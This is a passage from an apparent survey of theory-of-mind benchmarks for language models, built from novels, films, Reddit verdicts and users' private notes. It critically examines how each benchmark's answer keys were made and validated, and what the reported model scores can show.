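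A deeper problem is that a fictional character has no mind to check the answer key against. The callers in Common-ToM had real beliefs, even if nobody recorded them, but for Vautrin there is only what Balzac wrote and what readers can reasonably infer from it. Sometimes that is enough to settle the answer, as with the drugged wine. When it isn't, two careful readers can disagree about a character's motive, with no further fact to show that one of them is wrong.

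An answer key based on readers' interpretations may still measure the right thing. In daily life, people rarely get to check their guesses about others either, and much of social understanding consists of seeing what other informed people would see. Someone who finds nothing hurtful in a remark that every other listener finds cruel has missed something, whatever the speaker intended. Novelists rely on this ability when they leave a motive unstated and expect readers to work it out.

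The argument works only if readers share the interpretation, and CharToM-QA provides limited evidence that they do. Each answer comes from one person's note. The annotators in the audit judged whether a note was acceptable, which is easier than arriving at the same idea independently. A person can also accept one explanation while finding another more convincing. If several readers had answered each question before seeing the note, their agreement would have shown which interpretations were widely shared.

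Even then, the agreement would be among a particular group of readers. CharToM-QA's notes are about Chinese translations of European and North American novels, and Yang, Xu and colleagues point out that literary interpretation varies between cultures. Readers elsewhere might agree just as strongly on a different explanation of why Emma Bovary is unhappy.

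## MoMentS and LF-VideoQA: characters in films and screenplays

Films usually show what characters think and feel instead of stating it, so viewers have to work it out from what the characters say and do, how they look at each other and what they have witnessed. MoMentS and LF-VideoQA are both tests built from films. For MoMentS, people watched short films and wrote the questions and answers, while for LF-VideoQA, language models wrote them after reading the screenplays of feature films.

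### MoMentS: viewers write the questions

*MOMENTS* (Villa-Cueva, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses 168 short films from the YouTube channel Omeleto. The films average about 15 minutes, and each tells a complete story with human actors. The researchers used GPT-4o to pick out films with promising social situations based on their synopses. Sixteen annotators, most of them undergraduates in psychology and social sciences, then watched the films and wrote 2,335 questions with four options each.

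The questions cover all seven ATOMS categories, and a question can belong to more than one.

| Category | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intentions | 1,026 | Why does the old man hand over a beer and leave the cabin? (So the other man will follow and they can talk.) |
| Emotions | 599 | How do the two women feel? (One is annoyed, the other angry.) |
| Desires | 386 | What does the girl want after reading the sign? (To go inside.) |
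| Beliefs | 379 | What does the woman think of the man watching TV? (That he is aggressive.) |
| Knowledge | 329 | Why does the bottle interest the soldier? (He doesn't know what is in it.) |
| Percepts | 316 | Why didn't the woman protect herself? (The man came from behind.) |
| Non-literal communication | 222 | Why does he ask the other man if he likes his work? (He is being sarcastic.) |

Only one annotator wrote each question and its correct answer, which is a risk when a character's motives are mixed. In one film, a woman who is ill starts taking down sticky notes. She could easily have both of the motives that appear as separate answer options: to live in the present instead of fearing the future, and to seem to have moved on so that her family will be optimistic.

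However, other viewers mostly agreed with the annotators. Three people each answered 100 questions after watching the film from the beginning with sound. They averaged 86%, and their majority vote matched the answer key on 91%. By comparison, people who knew the novels in CharToM-QA matched its key on 62% of questions.

### Distractors that give the answer away

People often write wrong options that a model can identify as wrong without watching the video. In an early pilot, four small models scored between 55% and 61% when given only the question and options, compared with 25% for guessing.

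Villa-Cueva and colleagues had annotators write questions one week and distractors for each other's questions the next. As they worked, a GPT-4o model tried to answer each question six times, with the options shuffled and no information from the film. If the model was right at least five times, the software flagged the distractors as biased.

In the finished benchmark, the same four models scored between 35% and 40% without the film, which is a large improvement but still 10 to 15 points above chance. The threshold may be partly responsible for the remaining gap, since a question still passed if the model answered it correctly four times out of six.

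### What video added to dialogue

The table shows scores on short clips, averaging 42 seconds, that contain the moment in question.

| Model | Question and options only | With transcript | With transcript and video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 VL 7B | 36.1% | 38.4% | 44.3% |
| LongVA 7B | 34.9% | 41.5% | 44.5% |
| InternVL2.5 8B | 36.3% | 45.4% | 51.8% |
| LLaVA-Video 7B | 40.1% | 45.6% | 52.0% |
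| LLaVA-Video 72B | not reported | 62.1% | 67.7% |

LLaVA-Video 7B got most of its score without the transcript or video. The transcript added about five points, and the video added another six. Giving models the film from the beginning usually lowered their scores slightly.

Video helped most on questions that annotators had marked as depending on body language, adding eight points on average. Villa-Cueva and colleagues conclude that models make too little use of the video. Some of the gain may have come from the video showing who was talking, since the transcription software missed or misattributed 36% of the speech in a check of 50 films.

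In *Cognitive Chain-of-Thought (CoCoT)*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested newer models on frames from the films. GPT-4o scored 71%, Gemini 3.0 Flash 65% and GPT-5.2 63%. Gemini 3.0 Flash reached 71% when prompted to describe what was visible, then interpret the situation, then consider social norms. The ranking is doubtful because some of the published scores, such as 55.00% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, are impossible with 2,335 questions. Some models may have answered only a subset.

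GPT-4o still scores about 15 points below the human viewers. On CoMMET, where Chen and colleagues used model-written stories to cover the same seven categories, it did slightly better than people. The two tests differ in too many ways to show that the human-made drama caused the gap.

### LF-VideoQA: from screenplay to answer key

Shaar, Thymes and colleagues (2026), in *LF-VIDEOQA*, collected the screenplays of 94 feature films released in 2023 or later. Language models turned them into 6,327 questions, which other models then had to answer in their own words:

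1. Qwen3.5-27B splits each screenplay into scenes and uses the film's subtitles to work out when each scene occurs.
2. It divides each scene into events and lists who takes part in each event and who witnesses it. Someone who is asleep or in another room does not count as a witness.
3. For every character, it goes through the film scene by scene and updates a record of what that character has seen, been told, believed and inferred. The record also marks false beliefs and changes of mind.
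4. It adds what each character thinks the others believe.
5. GPT-5.6-sol receives the part of the record that concerns one character and one moment, and writes a question. It also has to supply a wrong answer that a careless viewer might give, and it can decline if the material offers none.
6. GPT-5.6-sol writes a reference answer and a rubric, which is a list of claims that a good answer should contain. It then checks each claim against the screenplay and removes or rewrites any that the text does not support.

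The final check is necessary because the record of beliefs is a model's interpretation and can be wrong. The rubric separates core claims, which a complete answer must include, from optional background. Recall is the share of core claims that an answer includes, as judged by another model, GPT-5.6-luna.

The most common questions are about how a character learned something (1,463) and what a character thinks of a claim (1,151). Only 325 concern a false belief that a character is about to act on, and 240 are directly about what one character thinks another believes.

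### Logan's trust in Wade

In *Deadpool & Wolverine* (2024), Wade needs Logan's help. One question about the film is "At Wade's apartment, how has Logan's trust in Wade evolved since recruitment?" The answer depends on a promise about the TVA, an agency that polices the film's timelines.

| Minute | Event | Effect on Logan |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | Wade promises that the TVA can repair Logan's ruined world. | He believes it. |
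| 61 | Wade admits he isn't sure the TVA can fix anything. | He learns that the promise was unreliable. |
| 112 | The TVA declines to rewrite Logan's past. | He sees that the promise was false. |

The evidence spans 83 minutes, from the promise to the scene in the apartment, and no single scene contains both the false belief and its correction. ToMi's generator could not produce this question by recording who was present, because Logan hears Wade make the promise. The answer depends on whether Logan believes him and how that changes.

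### Recall with and without the screenplay

Shaar and colleagues tested only open models. Qwen3.8 27B had the best recall, 51%, when given the screenplay. The table shows how another model, Qwen3.6, did with different versions of the same films.

| What Qwen3.6 received | Recall |
|---|---|
| Screenplay | 47% |
| Video frames and subtitles | 28% |
| Written captions of the video, and subtitles | 22% |
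| Subtitles | 15% |
| Video frames | 9% |
| Written captions | 1% |

The best result without a screenplay was 28%, from frames and subtitles together. Evidently, neither dialogue nor pictures were enough alone. The screenplay has an advantage because the answer key came from it. The video condition also used only one silent frame every five seconds, so a glance could easily fall between frames.

Some of the missing recall has little to do with understanding minds. One question about *Beau Is Afraid* (2023) is how Grace's view of Beau has changed by the time she is in the garage. Qwen3.6 replied that there was no such scene in the garage, both when given captions and subtitles and when given frames and subtitles.

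The rubrics can also reject sensible answers. Another question is how Wade's approach to Logan changes. Working from the screenplay, Qwen3.6 described Wade first exploiting Logan and finally inviting him home as a friend. It got credit for only one of the two core claims because it didn't mention that Wade trusts Logan enough to follow his advice. A strict rubric is useful here because "they start out hostile and end up as friends" would fit most films about reluctant partners. But even a viewer who understood the film perfectly might not mention that Wade follows Logan's advice.

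Shaar and colleagues did not test people on the questions, so it is unclear how far 51% is below what an attentive viewer would score.

### Checking a machine-made answer key

In the main quality check, two annotators reviewed 150 questions and their 494 claims. Both would have kept 83.3% of the questions and 85.3% of the reference answers, and both judged 80.4% of the claims factually supported. If the remaining claims were distributed randomly across the questions, about half the questions would contain at least one.

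The annotators gave the same verdict 81% to 97% of the time, depending on the criterion, but Shaar and colleagues report limited agreement after adjusting for chance. This can happen when nearly all verdicts are favourable. Two people who each approved 90% of the questions at random would agree 82% of the time. The audit therefore suggests that most questions are usable, but provides weaker evidence that people can reliably identify the bad ones.

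These results show that machines can produce all the questions and answers for a benchmark based on human-authored drama. This is attractive partly because it costs less. Annotation for MoMentS cost $8,745, or about $3.75 per question, while writing and checking LF-VideoQA's questions cost about $1,200 in model fees, or 19 cents each. Preparing the screenplays for LF-VideoQA also took about 800 hours of GPU time. But MoMentS's answers come from people who watched the films, whereas LF-VideoQA's answers can be wrong for a viewer wherever the finished film differs from the script.

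Wei, Ni and colleagues used more human checking in *MovieGraph-ToM*. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a map of mental states and causes for each of 30 feature films, at least two other models reviewed each link, and disagreements went to a human expert or a specialised model. The maps supplied about 65,600 questions, which models answered from up to five still images and the relevant part of the script. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 92%, but drafting the maps may have given it an advantage.

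### Recent films and obscure films

MovieGraph-ToM's films come from a collection published in 2020, so models have had years to learn about them. Shaar and colleagues chose films from 2023 onwards to reduce the risk that models would already know them. But these include *Barbie* and *Oppenheimer*, and a model trained in 2025 or 2026 has probably seen many summaries and reviews of both.

Shaar and colleagues do not report a question-only test, which would have helped measure how much models had memorized. Qwen3.6's 1% recall from captions is mildly reassuring, since a model that had memorized the films well could have scored higher. But it may have left out memorized details because the captions didn't support them.

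MoMentS instead relies on its short films being little known. Villa-Cueva and colleagues cite evidence that language models contain much less information about these films than about the sitcom *Friends*. Little-known films attract less commentary as they age, so their obscurity may protect the benchmark for longer.

### What a screenplay supplies

Common-ToM's annotators had only phone calls between two people to work from, whereas a screenplay identifies everyone in a scene and describes what they do. It can mark a line as whispered, and it distinguishes between a character speaking just out of view, who can hear the others, and a narrator who isn't there. It also contains the whole story, so a model can check whether a promise made early on turns out to be false.

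It still doesn't settle what every character believes, so Shaar and colleagues had to write rules. A character who is told something and shows no doubt counts as believing it. But a claim that a character accepted what someone said needs a visible response, so a silent listener could count as believing a statement but not as accepting it.

If a film character shows no doubt about a claim, it is more reasonable to assume they believe it than it would be for a real person. Screenwriters, actors and editors want the audience to follow the story, so they usually show a doubt that matters later with a line or a close-up. A real colleague who hears a promise in a meeting and says nothing may not believe it. This could make characters easier to understand than real people, although neither benchmark tests that with comparable questions about unscripted footage.

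Films also withhold information, but they often reveal it by the end. In *Oppenheimer*, Lewis Strauss sees Einstein walk past him after a private talk with Oppenheimer, and comes to believe that Oppenheimer turned Einstein against him. He never learns otherwise. At the very end, the audience finds out what the two men said, so the people writing the answer key can mark Strauss's belief as false. With a real conversation that nobody else heard, they might not know what was said.

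## SUITE and ThoughtTrace: people's own accounts of what they think

Benchmarks about real people have mostly relied on outsiders' judgments of what those people thought, as in Common-ToM, or on goals that researchers assigned to them, as in CaSiNo. The alternative is to ask the people themselves, which in the staff meeting story would mean asking Owen when he thought the meeting started.

Two datasets from 2026 use people's own accounts of what they think to test theory of mind. SUITE uses opinions people posted on Reddit, and ThoughtTrace uses private notes people wrote while chatting with a language model. Psychologists have run tests of this kind since the early 1990s, and their results give some idea of how well anyone can guess another person's thoughts.

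### Empathic accuracy

The psychologist William Ickes and his colleagues developed the standard method. Two people talk while a camera records them. Each then watches the recording alone, stops it wherever they remember having a thought or feeling, and writes down what it was. Next, each watches the recording again, stopping where the other person reported something, and guesses what that person thought or felt. In another version, people who weren't part of the conversation do the guessing. Hodges, Kezer and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Actual and Presumed Links between Accurately Inferring Contents of Other People's Minds*, argue that the correct answers more or less have to come from the person who had the thoughts, because thoughts are subjective.

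Independent raters compare each guess with the report, for example on a scale from 0 (different content) to 2 (essentially the same). The score is the percentage of possible points the guesser earned. Ickes called this "empathic accuracy". Some researchers now prefer "inferential accuracy" because the skill need not involve empathy. *Inferential accuracy in classroom contexts* gives the example of a poker player who uses it to win an opponent's money.

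People score low on this test. Ickes told Bye (2011) that strangers average about 20% and close friends about 30%, with married couples about level with friends or slightly higher. He put the baseline at about 5% and said scores seem to peak at around 60%. In *Empathic Accuracy and Observed Demand Behavior in Couples*, men averaged 20% when guessing their partners' thoughts.

Scores were lower still in *It Is Hard to Read Minds without Words* (Hodges and Kezer, 2021), where 326 American students guessed what nine men from the Middle East had been thinking during filmed interviews and averaged 9%. The men were often thinking about something other than what they were saying. One said he didn't like to describe himself, but was thinking about an idea he had recently had, "don't follow yourself". Students did better when their guesses stayed close to the men's words. They also did better when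 they relied on stereotypes, many of which were neutral or positive. A guesser can therefore earn points without knowing much about the individual.

Hodges and Kezer also describe an experiment that compared versions of a recording. People who only heard the conversation guessed about as well as people who also saw it. People who read a transcript did worse than both groups, but better than people who watched the video without sound. Text therefore carries much, but not all, of the useful information.

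A language model that scored 30% under the same conditions would do about as well as a close friend, but without the human scores, that result would probably look like a failure.

### SUITE: predicting one person's verdict

Zhenze Mo, Chance Jiajie Li and colleagues object that most benchmarks test what people in general would think. They cite a finding that for 26% of benchmark items, fewer than half of people agree on the answer. A benchmark that accepts only one answer to such an item treats everyone else as wrong, even if they just see the situation differently.

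Their alternative, SUITE, appeared in *ToM4AI 2026*, a volume of workshop papers edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues. It uses "Am I The Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other users reply with a verdict, usually "YTA" ("you're the asshole") or "NTA" ("not the asshole"), and often explain it. In SUITE, models predict the views of these commenters, not of the people who posted. It covers 38 commenters with long histories, which average over 6,000 words.

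Mo and colleagues write the task as *ŷ = f(P, Cᵤ)*, where *P* is a post, *Cᵤ* is the set of earlier comments by user *u*, and *ŷ* is the model's prediction of that user's view. The benchmark has 227 multiple-choice questions of three types, based on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's analysis of arguments.

For example, suppose a man reads his adult sister's diary because he is worried about her, and then denies it. A commenter replies that he was wrong because she has a right to privacy. The questions and answers might be:

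| Type | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Stance | What is this commenter's verdict? | He was in the wrong. |
| Evidence | Which fact matters most to this commenter? | He read her diary. |
| Warrant | Which principle connects that fact to the verdict? | Respect for personal boundaries |

Another commenter might reach the same verdict because he lied about it, which would change the last two answers. SUITE sorts these principles into ten categories, including fairness, honesty, loyalty and preventing harm.

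### What SUITE's answer key records

The answer to a stance question is the commenter's published moral verdict on who was at fault, which needn't involve any view about what the people in the story were thinking. SUITE also leaves out verdicts that blame everybody or nobody, as well as requests for more information, so it covers only people's clearer judgments.

For the other two types of question, a pair of annotators read each comment and decided which facts and principle it relied on. They agreed in 106 of 112 sampled cases, but a language model helped them keep their labels consistent, which may have steered them towards the same answers. Their labels resemble those in Common-ToM, although it is easier to interpret someone explaining an opinion than someone chatting to a friend. Only the stance questions, about a third of the total, have answers that come directly from the person who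 wrote the comment.

A commenter's explanation may also differ from what led to the verdict. People often form a judgment quickly and then look for reasons, and on a public forum they may choose the reasons most likely to persuade others. Mo and colleagues accept this limit and say that SUITE tests whether models can infer the reasoning people express, not their true psychological states.

### Whose history does the model need?

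Mo and colleagues tested three models with the commenter's own history, with another commenter's history, and with the post alone. The second condition is the important control, because a model that learns about the commenter from their history should do worse when given someone else's.

| Model and questions | Own history | Another person's history | No history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Flash, all questions | 55.5% | 52.4% | 51.5% |
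| Qwen-Plus, all questions | 53.1% | 48.8% | 48.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, all questions | 53.3% | 53.7% | 40.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, stance | 77.6% | 77.6% | 35.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, warrant | 39.5% | 39.5% | 43.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, evidence | 44.0% | 44.0% | 41.3% |

Mo and colleagues conclude that an individual's history helps models reason beyond surface patterns, but the control gives this little support. Out of 227 questions, Qwen-Flash answered only seven more correctly with the right person's history than with the wrong person's, and Qwen-Plus about ten more. Differences this small could be due to chance.

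Llama's stance score more than doubled when the model saw a history, whether the commenter's own or someone else's, so it may have been learning how people on the forum usually judge these conflicts. But its scores with the two kinds of history were identical in all three categories, which is suspicious. The three scores with the commenter's own history also imply an overall score of 53.7%, not the reported 53.3%. Somebody may have copied one set of results into the other, or the histories may never have been swapped for this model.

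There is also no human baseline. People who read the same histories might do much better than the models, or 6,000 words of comments about other conflicts might not help them much in predicting a commenter's view of this one. Mo and colleagues report that some commenters apply different principles in different situations, which would limit anyone's accuracy. They propose retesting people to measure how stable their answers are. If commenters gave a different verdict on the same post a month later, we couldn't reasonably expect a model to match their first verdict every time.

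*HugAgent* (2025), a related benchmark by several of the same researchers, combines questionnaires with interviews in which people think aloud about healthcare, surveillance and zoning, rather than relying on forum posts. A model receives part of a person's earlier views and has to predict their responses and reasoning in new situations. Interviewing takes longer than collecting comments, but an interviewer can ask about a reason that a commenter would have left out.

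### ThoughtTrace: notes written during a conversation

For *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) collected thoughts closer to when people had them. They recruited 1,058 participants through Prolific, a website for paid research studies. Each participant chose two everyday tasks, such as planning a trip, and had ten minutes to work on each with one of 20 language models, without knowing which.

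Participants could use a button under each message they sent to record why they sent it, and a button under each of the model's replies to record their reaction. The model never saw these notes. The dataset has 2,155 conversations, with 17,058 messages and 10,174 recorded thoughts, so at least 40% of the messages have no thought attached.

In one conversation, a user who weighs 110 kg asks for a three-day workout plan. The model gives one, along with advice on nutrition, cardio and supplements. The user then asks for a five-day diet. Privately, the user was annoyed by the response to the workout request: "I didn't ask for tips, next steps, nutrition."

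### How well models inferred the thoughts

Jin and colleagues had three models infer participants' reasons from the conversation so far. When inferring reactions, the models also saw the participant's next message if there was one. Another model scored each guess from 1 (no meaningful overlap with the real thought) to 5 (a full match). In a separate test, the models predicted the participant's next message with and without the recorded thoughts, and the predictions were scored out of 100 for similarity to the actual message.

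| Model | Reasons (1–5) | Reactions (1–5) | Next message without thoughts (0–100) | Next message with thoughts (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.83 | 2.36 | 21.4 | 27.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.02 | 2.87 | 22.1 | 28.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.94 | 2.40 | 21.3 | 35.5 |

On average, the models' guesses overlapped only partly with the users' real thoughts. Jin and colleagues conclude that models have difficulty inferring thoughts, but people may too. Gemini guessed that the user with the workout plan was satisfied, and received the lowest possible score. Most people would probably have guessed the same, since the user's next message asked for more of the kind of advice that had privately annoyed them.

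Converted to a scale from 0 to 100, the models' average scores are about 48 for reasons and 39 for reactions, well above the 20% that Ickes gives for strangers. This does not show that the models are better at reading minds, because the reasons for sending a message are often fairly obvious from the message, and the raters and scoring scales were different. Little can be learned from the models' scores unless people guess the same thoughts for comparison.

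Simple baselines would help too. Jin and colleagues measured how much of a participant's reason was already in the message, and the average was 3.22 out of 5. That is higher than any model's score for inferring reasons, though the two scales are worded differently. Repeating the message might therefore score about as well as the models' guesses. Because 72% of reactions were plainly positive, a model that always guessed "I'm happy with this answer" might also get a respectable score.

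### Did the thoughts improve assistance?

When models were given participants' recorded thoughts, their average score for predicting the next message rose from 21.6 to 30.6. In one conversation, a participant received a long itinerary for Paris and privately noted that it was "too much data". Without this note, all three models predicted that the participant would continue discussing the details of the trip, but with it they correctly predicted a request for a shorter list.

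The gain may be smaller in ordinary use, because Jin and colleagues included only examples with thoughts that a language model had rated as informative. Participants could also add thoughts at any time, even after the conversation, so some reactions may describe a decision they had already acted on. Each thought has a timestamp, so researchers could repeat the test using only thoughts written before the next message.

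More information about someone's thoughts can also mislead a model. One participant, who wanted to learn the piano, complained privately about too many bullet points. Gemini predicted that the next message would ask for paragraphs, but the participant never mentioned the formatting in the conversation.

Jin and colleagues then tested whether thoughts could help train a better assistant. They used GPT-5.4 to rewrite replies that participants had disliked so that the new versions addressed the complaints. They then trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, to prefer the rewrites to the originals. For comparison, they also made rewrites based only on users' next messages, using ThoughtTrace and WildChat, an older collection of chatbot conversations. The last column shows how often a judge preferred each model's answers on Arena-Hard, a general instruction-following test, after adjusting for style.

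| Training data | Rewritten replies | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0 | 22.5% |
| WildChat, based on messages | 1,000 | 41.5% |
| ThoughtTrace, based on messages | 450 | 43.6% |
| ThoughtTrace, based on thoughts | 1,000 | 48.1% |

Most of the improvement came from training on GPT-5.4's rewrites of any kind. Thoughts added another 4.5 points over messages from the same conversations, but they supplied more than twice as many examples. Jin and colleagues count the extra examples as part of the value of thoughts, since people often don't voice their dissatisfaction. That seems right for anyone deciding whether to collect thoughts, but a comparison with equal numbers of examples would show whether each thought is also more useful than a message.

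The test does not show that the assistant became better at understanding the people who wrote the notes. To show that, researchers would have to give participants the new replies and ask whether they preferred them.

### What self-reports miss

People can report only the thoughts they notice and are willing to write down. Asking for a report can also change what they think. Jin and colleagues describe their data as thoughts "as reported", not as they occurred, because participants who know they will have to explain themselves may form clearer or stronger preferences than they otherwise would.

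The wording of the request also affects what participants write. ThoughtTrace's reaction box asked them where and why they were satisfied or dissatisfied, which encourages them to review the answer. A participant who was wondering whether they could afford the trip to Paris might leave that out. The tutorial also warned participants that researchers would evaluate the quality of their thoughts, and some notes read like explanations for a researcher. For example, the participant learning the piano explained one message by saying that they had answered the AI's question and provided more context, which describes the message more than any thought behind it.

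In Ickes's method, people report their thoughts after the conversation, so reporting doesn't interrupt it. But they may misremember their thoughts, or reconstruct a sensible explanation from what they see themselves doing on the recording. ThoughtTrace allows both immediate and later notes, so comparing the two would give some idea of how much the delay affects what people report.

Thoughts that nobody could infer are a different problem, and psychologists' methods suggest a solution. Several people could read each ThoughtTrace conversation and guess the participant's thoughts, and their guesses could be scored the same way as the models'. They would be at less of a disadvantage than the transcript readers in the study Hodges and Kezer describe, because the original conversation was also in text. Raters could then mark how closely each reported thought matches the participant's messages,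 as Hodges and Kezer's raters did with speech. If a model fails only on thoughts that people also miss, that is much weaker evidence of poor theory of mind than if it misses thoughts that most readers infer.

### Who takes part, and what models have already seen

Neither dataset represents people in general. The forum's users are mostly English-speaking and tend to be young and Western, and the 38 in SUITE also comment unusually often. Most of ThoughtTrace's participants use AI frequently, and many are aged 18 to 34 and have at least an undergraduate education. Mo and colleagues propose repeating their test on other platforms, which would show whether the results are specific to one forum.

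SUITE also risks contamination because its comments are public. A model may have trained on the discussion behind a question, including the comment it has to predict. Llama scored 35.5% on stance questions without any history, which suggests that it had not simply memorised the verdicts, but this is weak evidence about other models. Testing on comments posted after a model's training ended would be safer. ThoughtTrace's notes were new when Jin and colleagues collected them, but the dataset is now public, so later models may train on it.

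### Consent and privacy

SUITE's commenters chose to post in public, but they did not agree to have a model learn how they make moral judgments. Mo and colleagues had approval from an ethics board and replaced usernames with anonymous identifiers. This offers limited protection if the comments keep their original wording, because anyone could search for a distinctive sentence and find the account that posted it. Paraphrasing the comments would make that harder, but would also change some of the evidence about how each person thinks.

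ThoughtTrace's participants did give consent, and they could stop at any time. Jin and colleagues removed names and contact details, and the documentation forbids trying to identify participants or building systems that use people's inferred thoughts to manipulate or monitor them. However, the consent text promises anonymity without mentioning that the conversations and private notes would be published. The dataset's licence, CC-BY-4.0, permits almost any reuse with attribution, so the documentation's restrictions have little legal force.

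Private notes can reveal more than the conversations they accompany, and some of ThoughtTrace's conversations are about health, relationships and anxiety. Sclar and colleagues avoided this privacy problem in their work on ToMi by using invented characters. Researchers who need data from real people could explain in the consent form exactly what they will publish, let participants delete notes before release, and share the most personal material only with researchers who agree to binding conditions.

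## Design choices that let a score support a claim about social cognition

If a model correctly infers most of the private notes in a dataset like ThoughtTrace, its developers might claim that it answers as a perceptive person would, that it reasons about minds the way people do, or that people would find it easy to work with. Each claim needs different evidence, so it helps to decide which one the benchmark should support before writing the questions.

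### Answering, computing and interacting

In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Jennifer Hu, Felix Sosa and Tomer Ullman separate the claim that a model matches people's behaviour from the claim that it matches their computation. They describe theory of mind as working out the mental state, *M*, that caused someone's action, *A*. A model matches people's behaviour if it arrives at the same *M*, and matches their computation if it also does so by the same kind of process.

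Their example is the mirror test. Researchers put a red mark on the forehead of a child or an animal and then show it a mirror. If it touches its forehead, they conclude that it recognises itself. Suppose an engineer builds a robot with a single rule: if it detects a red dot, it raises its arm to its forehead. The robot passes, but we don't have to conclude that either the robot recognises itself or the test doesn't work on people, because the robot and the child can pass for different reasons. Kosinski offered much the same choice about language models that pass false-belief tasks.

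Hu and colleagues think this distinction explains much of the dispute over whether language models have theory of mind. Studies that conclude they do mostly compare the models' answers with people's, while studies that conclude they don't mostly use altered stories to show that the models compute their answers differently from people. Both sets of results can be correct because they test different things.

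The third claim is that a model can use theory of mind when interacting with a partner, which Riemer and colleagues call functional theory of mind. Psychologists have linked children's scores on standard tests to milestones in their social development. No comparable milestones exist for language models, as *Towards properly implementing Theory of Mind in AI systems* (2025) points out, so how well a model's score predicts its behaviour with real people is still unknown.

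| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The model answers as people do | Similar answers, and similar mistakes, across a broad sample of situations |
| It computes as people do | The same answers when only the surface changes, answers that fit together, and evidence from inside the model |
| It can use the ability with people | Better results in live interaction, including in its partners' judgment |

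Mistakes matter for the first claim because models and people can respond to a test in similar ways overall but make different mistakes. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave 54 language models a memory task that asked whether a letter matched the one two places earlier. Both people and models were more likely to report a false match on letters chosen to mislead them. But models also reported a match for 33% of ordinary non-matching letters, compared with 7% for people.

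For the second claim, *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model makes the same predictions in two situations with the same structure. In one, Jason has a box of fruit beside him and a basket of fruit 50 steps away. GPT-4o is given what he likes, what he thinks each container holds and what is really inside, and predicts which he will open. In the other, film genres replace the fruit and waiting time replaces walking distance, with one film starting in five minutes and the other in 90. Each of the 243 fruit problems has an exact counterpart about films.

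In both settings, GPT-4o's predictions were closest to those of a simple program that combines beliefs, desires and costs. However, its predictions about fruit correlated with its predictions about films at only 0.48. When it inferred beliefs and desires from the character's actions, the correlation between settings was 0.78 for beliefs and 0.18 for desires. Muchovej and colleagues expected values close to 1 and conclude that GPT-4o has no abstract theory of mind. Comparing the two settings is a good way to test the claim, but the result covers only one model from May 2024. The researchers also didn't give the problems to people, who might reasonably treat a long wait differently from a short walk.

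A model's written reasoning is limited evidence of how it reached its answer. *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025) found that small models could learn to score well on theory-of-mind benchmarks while writing very short, less meaningful reasoning. Evidently, a model can do well on these benchmarks without spelling out what each character believes. People don't spell this out either, and the models may have tracked beliefs without writing them down.

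### Psychologists' doubts about their own tests

In *What Do Theory-of-Mind Tasks Actually Measure?* (2020), François Quesque and Yves Rossetti concluded that most classic tests don't require anyone to represent another person's mental state. They proposed two criteria, which *The impact of state and trait general and social anxiety on theory of mind* summarises. A task must involve attributing mental states to others, and the person taking it must keep those states separate from their own.

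The Sally-Anne task meets both criteria because Sally's belief differs from what the child knows. In the Reading the Mind in the Eyes test, people look at photographs of eyes and choose a word for the feeling. On this analysis, the test meets neither criterion. *The theory of mind construct in adulthood* explains that recognising and categorising an expression may be enough to pass it.

*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* adds that the test must rule out simpler explanations for a right answer, such as keyword matching. This requirement matters more for language models.

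People in ordinary conversation agree about most things, so natural text can easily fail the requirement to keep minds separate. In most Common-ToM questions, for example, the callers agree about the proposition. Anyone building a benchmark from real conversations therefore has to look for passages where one person's belief or feeling differs from the other's, or from the reader's.

Theory of mind may also not be a single ability. *Empirical Failures of the Claim That Autistic People Lack a Theory of Mind* reports an average correlation of only 0.089 between the strange stories and the Eyes test, across 27 samples of people. *Minimal coherence among varied theory of mind measures in childhood and adulthood* reports minimal correlations among several tests in each age group studied: preschoolers, schoolchildren and adults.

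The first result is less surprising if the Eyes test measures emotion recognition. Unreliable tests also tend to correlate weakly, whatever they measure. *Reliability of Theory of Mind Tasks in Schizophrenia, ASD, and Nonclinical Populations* reports that the hinting task has an average internal consistency of 0.55 (1 is perfect) in people without a diagnosis. Two tests with that reliability could correlate at no more than about 0.55 even if they measured the same ability. That maximum is far above 0.089, so unreliability is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

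In *Rethinking Theory of Mind Benchmarks for LLMs*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue that these weaknesses carried over when researchers adapted the tests for language models. They point out that only about a fifth of the measures in Beaudoin and colleagues' inventory came with information about reliability or validity. Benchmark builders often report how well annotators agreed, but say little about whether the annotators understood the mental state they were labelling.

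Wang and colleagues' other main complaint is that the tests have test-takers observe social situations rather than take part in them. The person tested is a passive observer in 17 of the 23 classic tests that Quesque and Rossetti reviewed. An earlier survey of 21 papers on language models found that the model was a passive observer in 12 and an active participant in only three. Wang and colleagues want benchmarks to take account of what users need from a model and how they experience it.

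That would be better evidence for the claim about real partners but weaker evidence of understanding, because people may enjoy talking to a model that flatters and misreads them. Human-authored text doesn't solve the problem either, since a model reading the transcript of a phone call is as much an observer as one reading a story about Sally.

### Do the tests measure one ability in models?

If two benchmarks measure the same ability, they should rank models in a similar order, and benchmarks of unrelated abilities should agree less. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) recommends checking both.

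The first check, whether two theory-of-mind benchmarks agree, is easy to pass with language models, because both benchmarks could simply favour models that are better at nearly everything. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten common benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation in their scores.

Hou and colleagues tried to separate specific abilities from general capability. Of their 13 tasks, they grouped the false-belief stories from Strachan and colleagues' study with EPITOME's recursive mindreading task as social reasoning, and sorted the rest into four other groups, such as working memory. They predicted how an unseen family of models would do on each task from its general performance and its scores on the other tasks in the group. The predictions were no better than those made using random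 groups of the same size.

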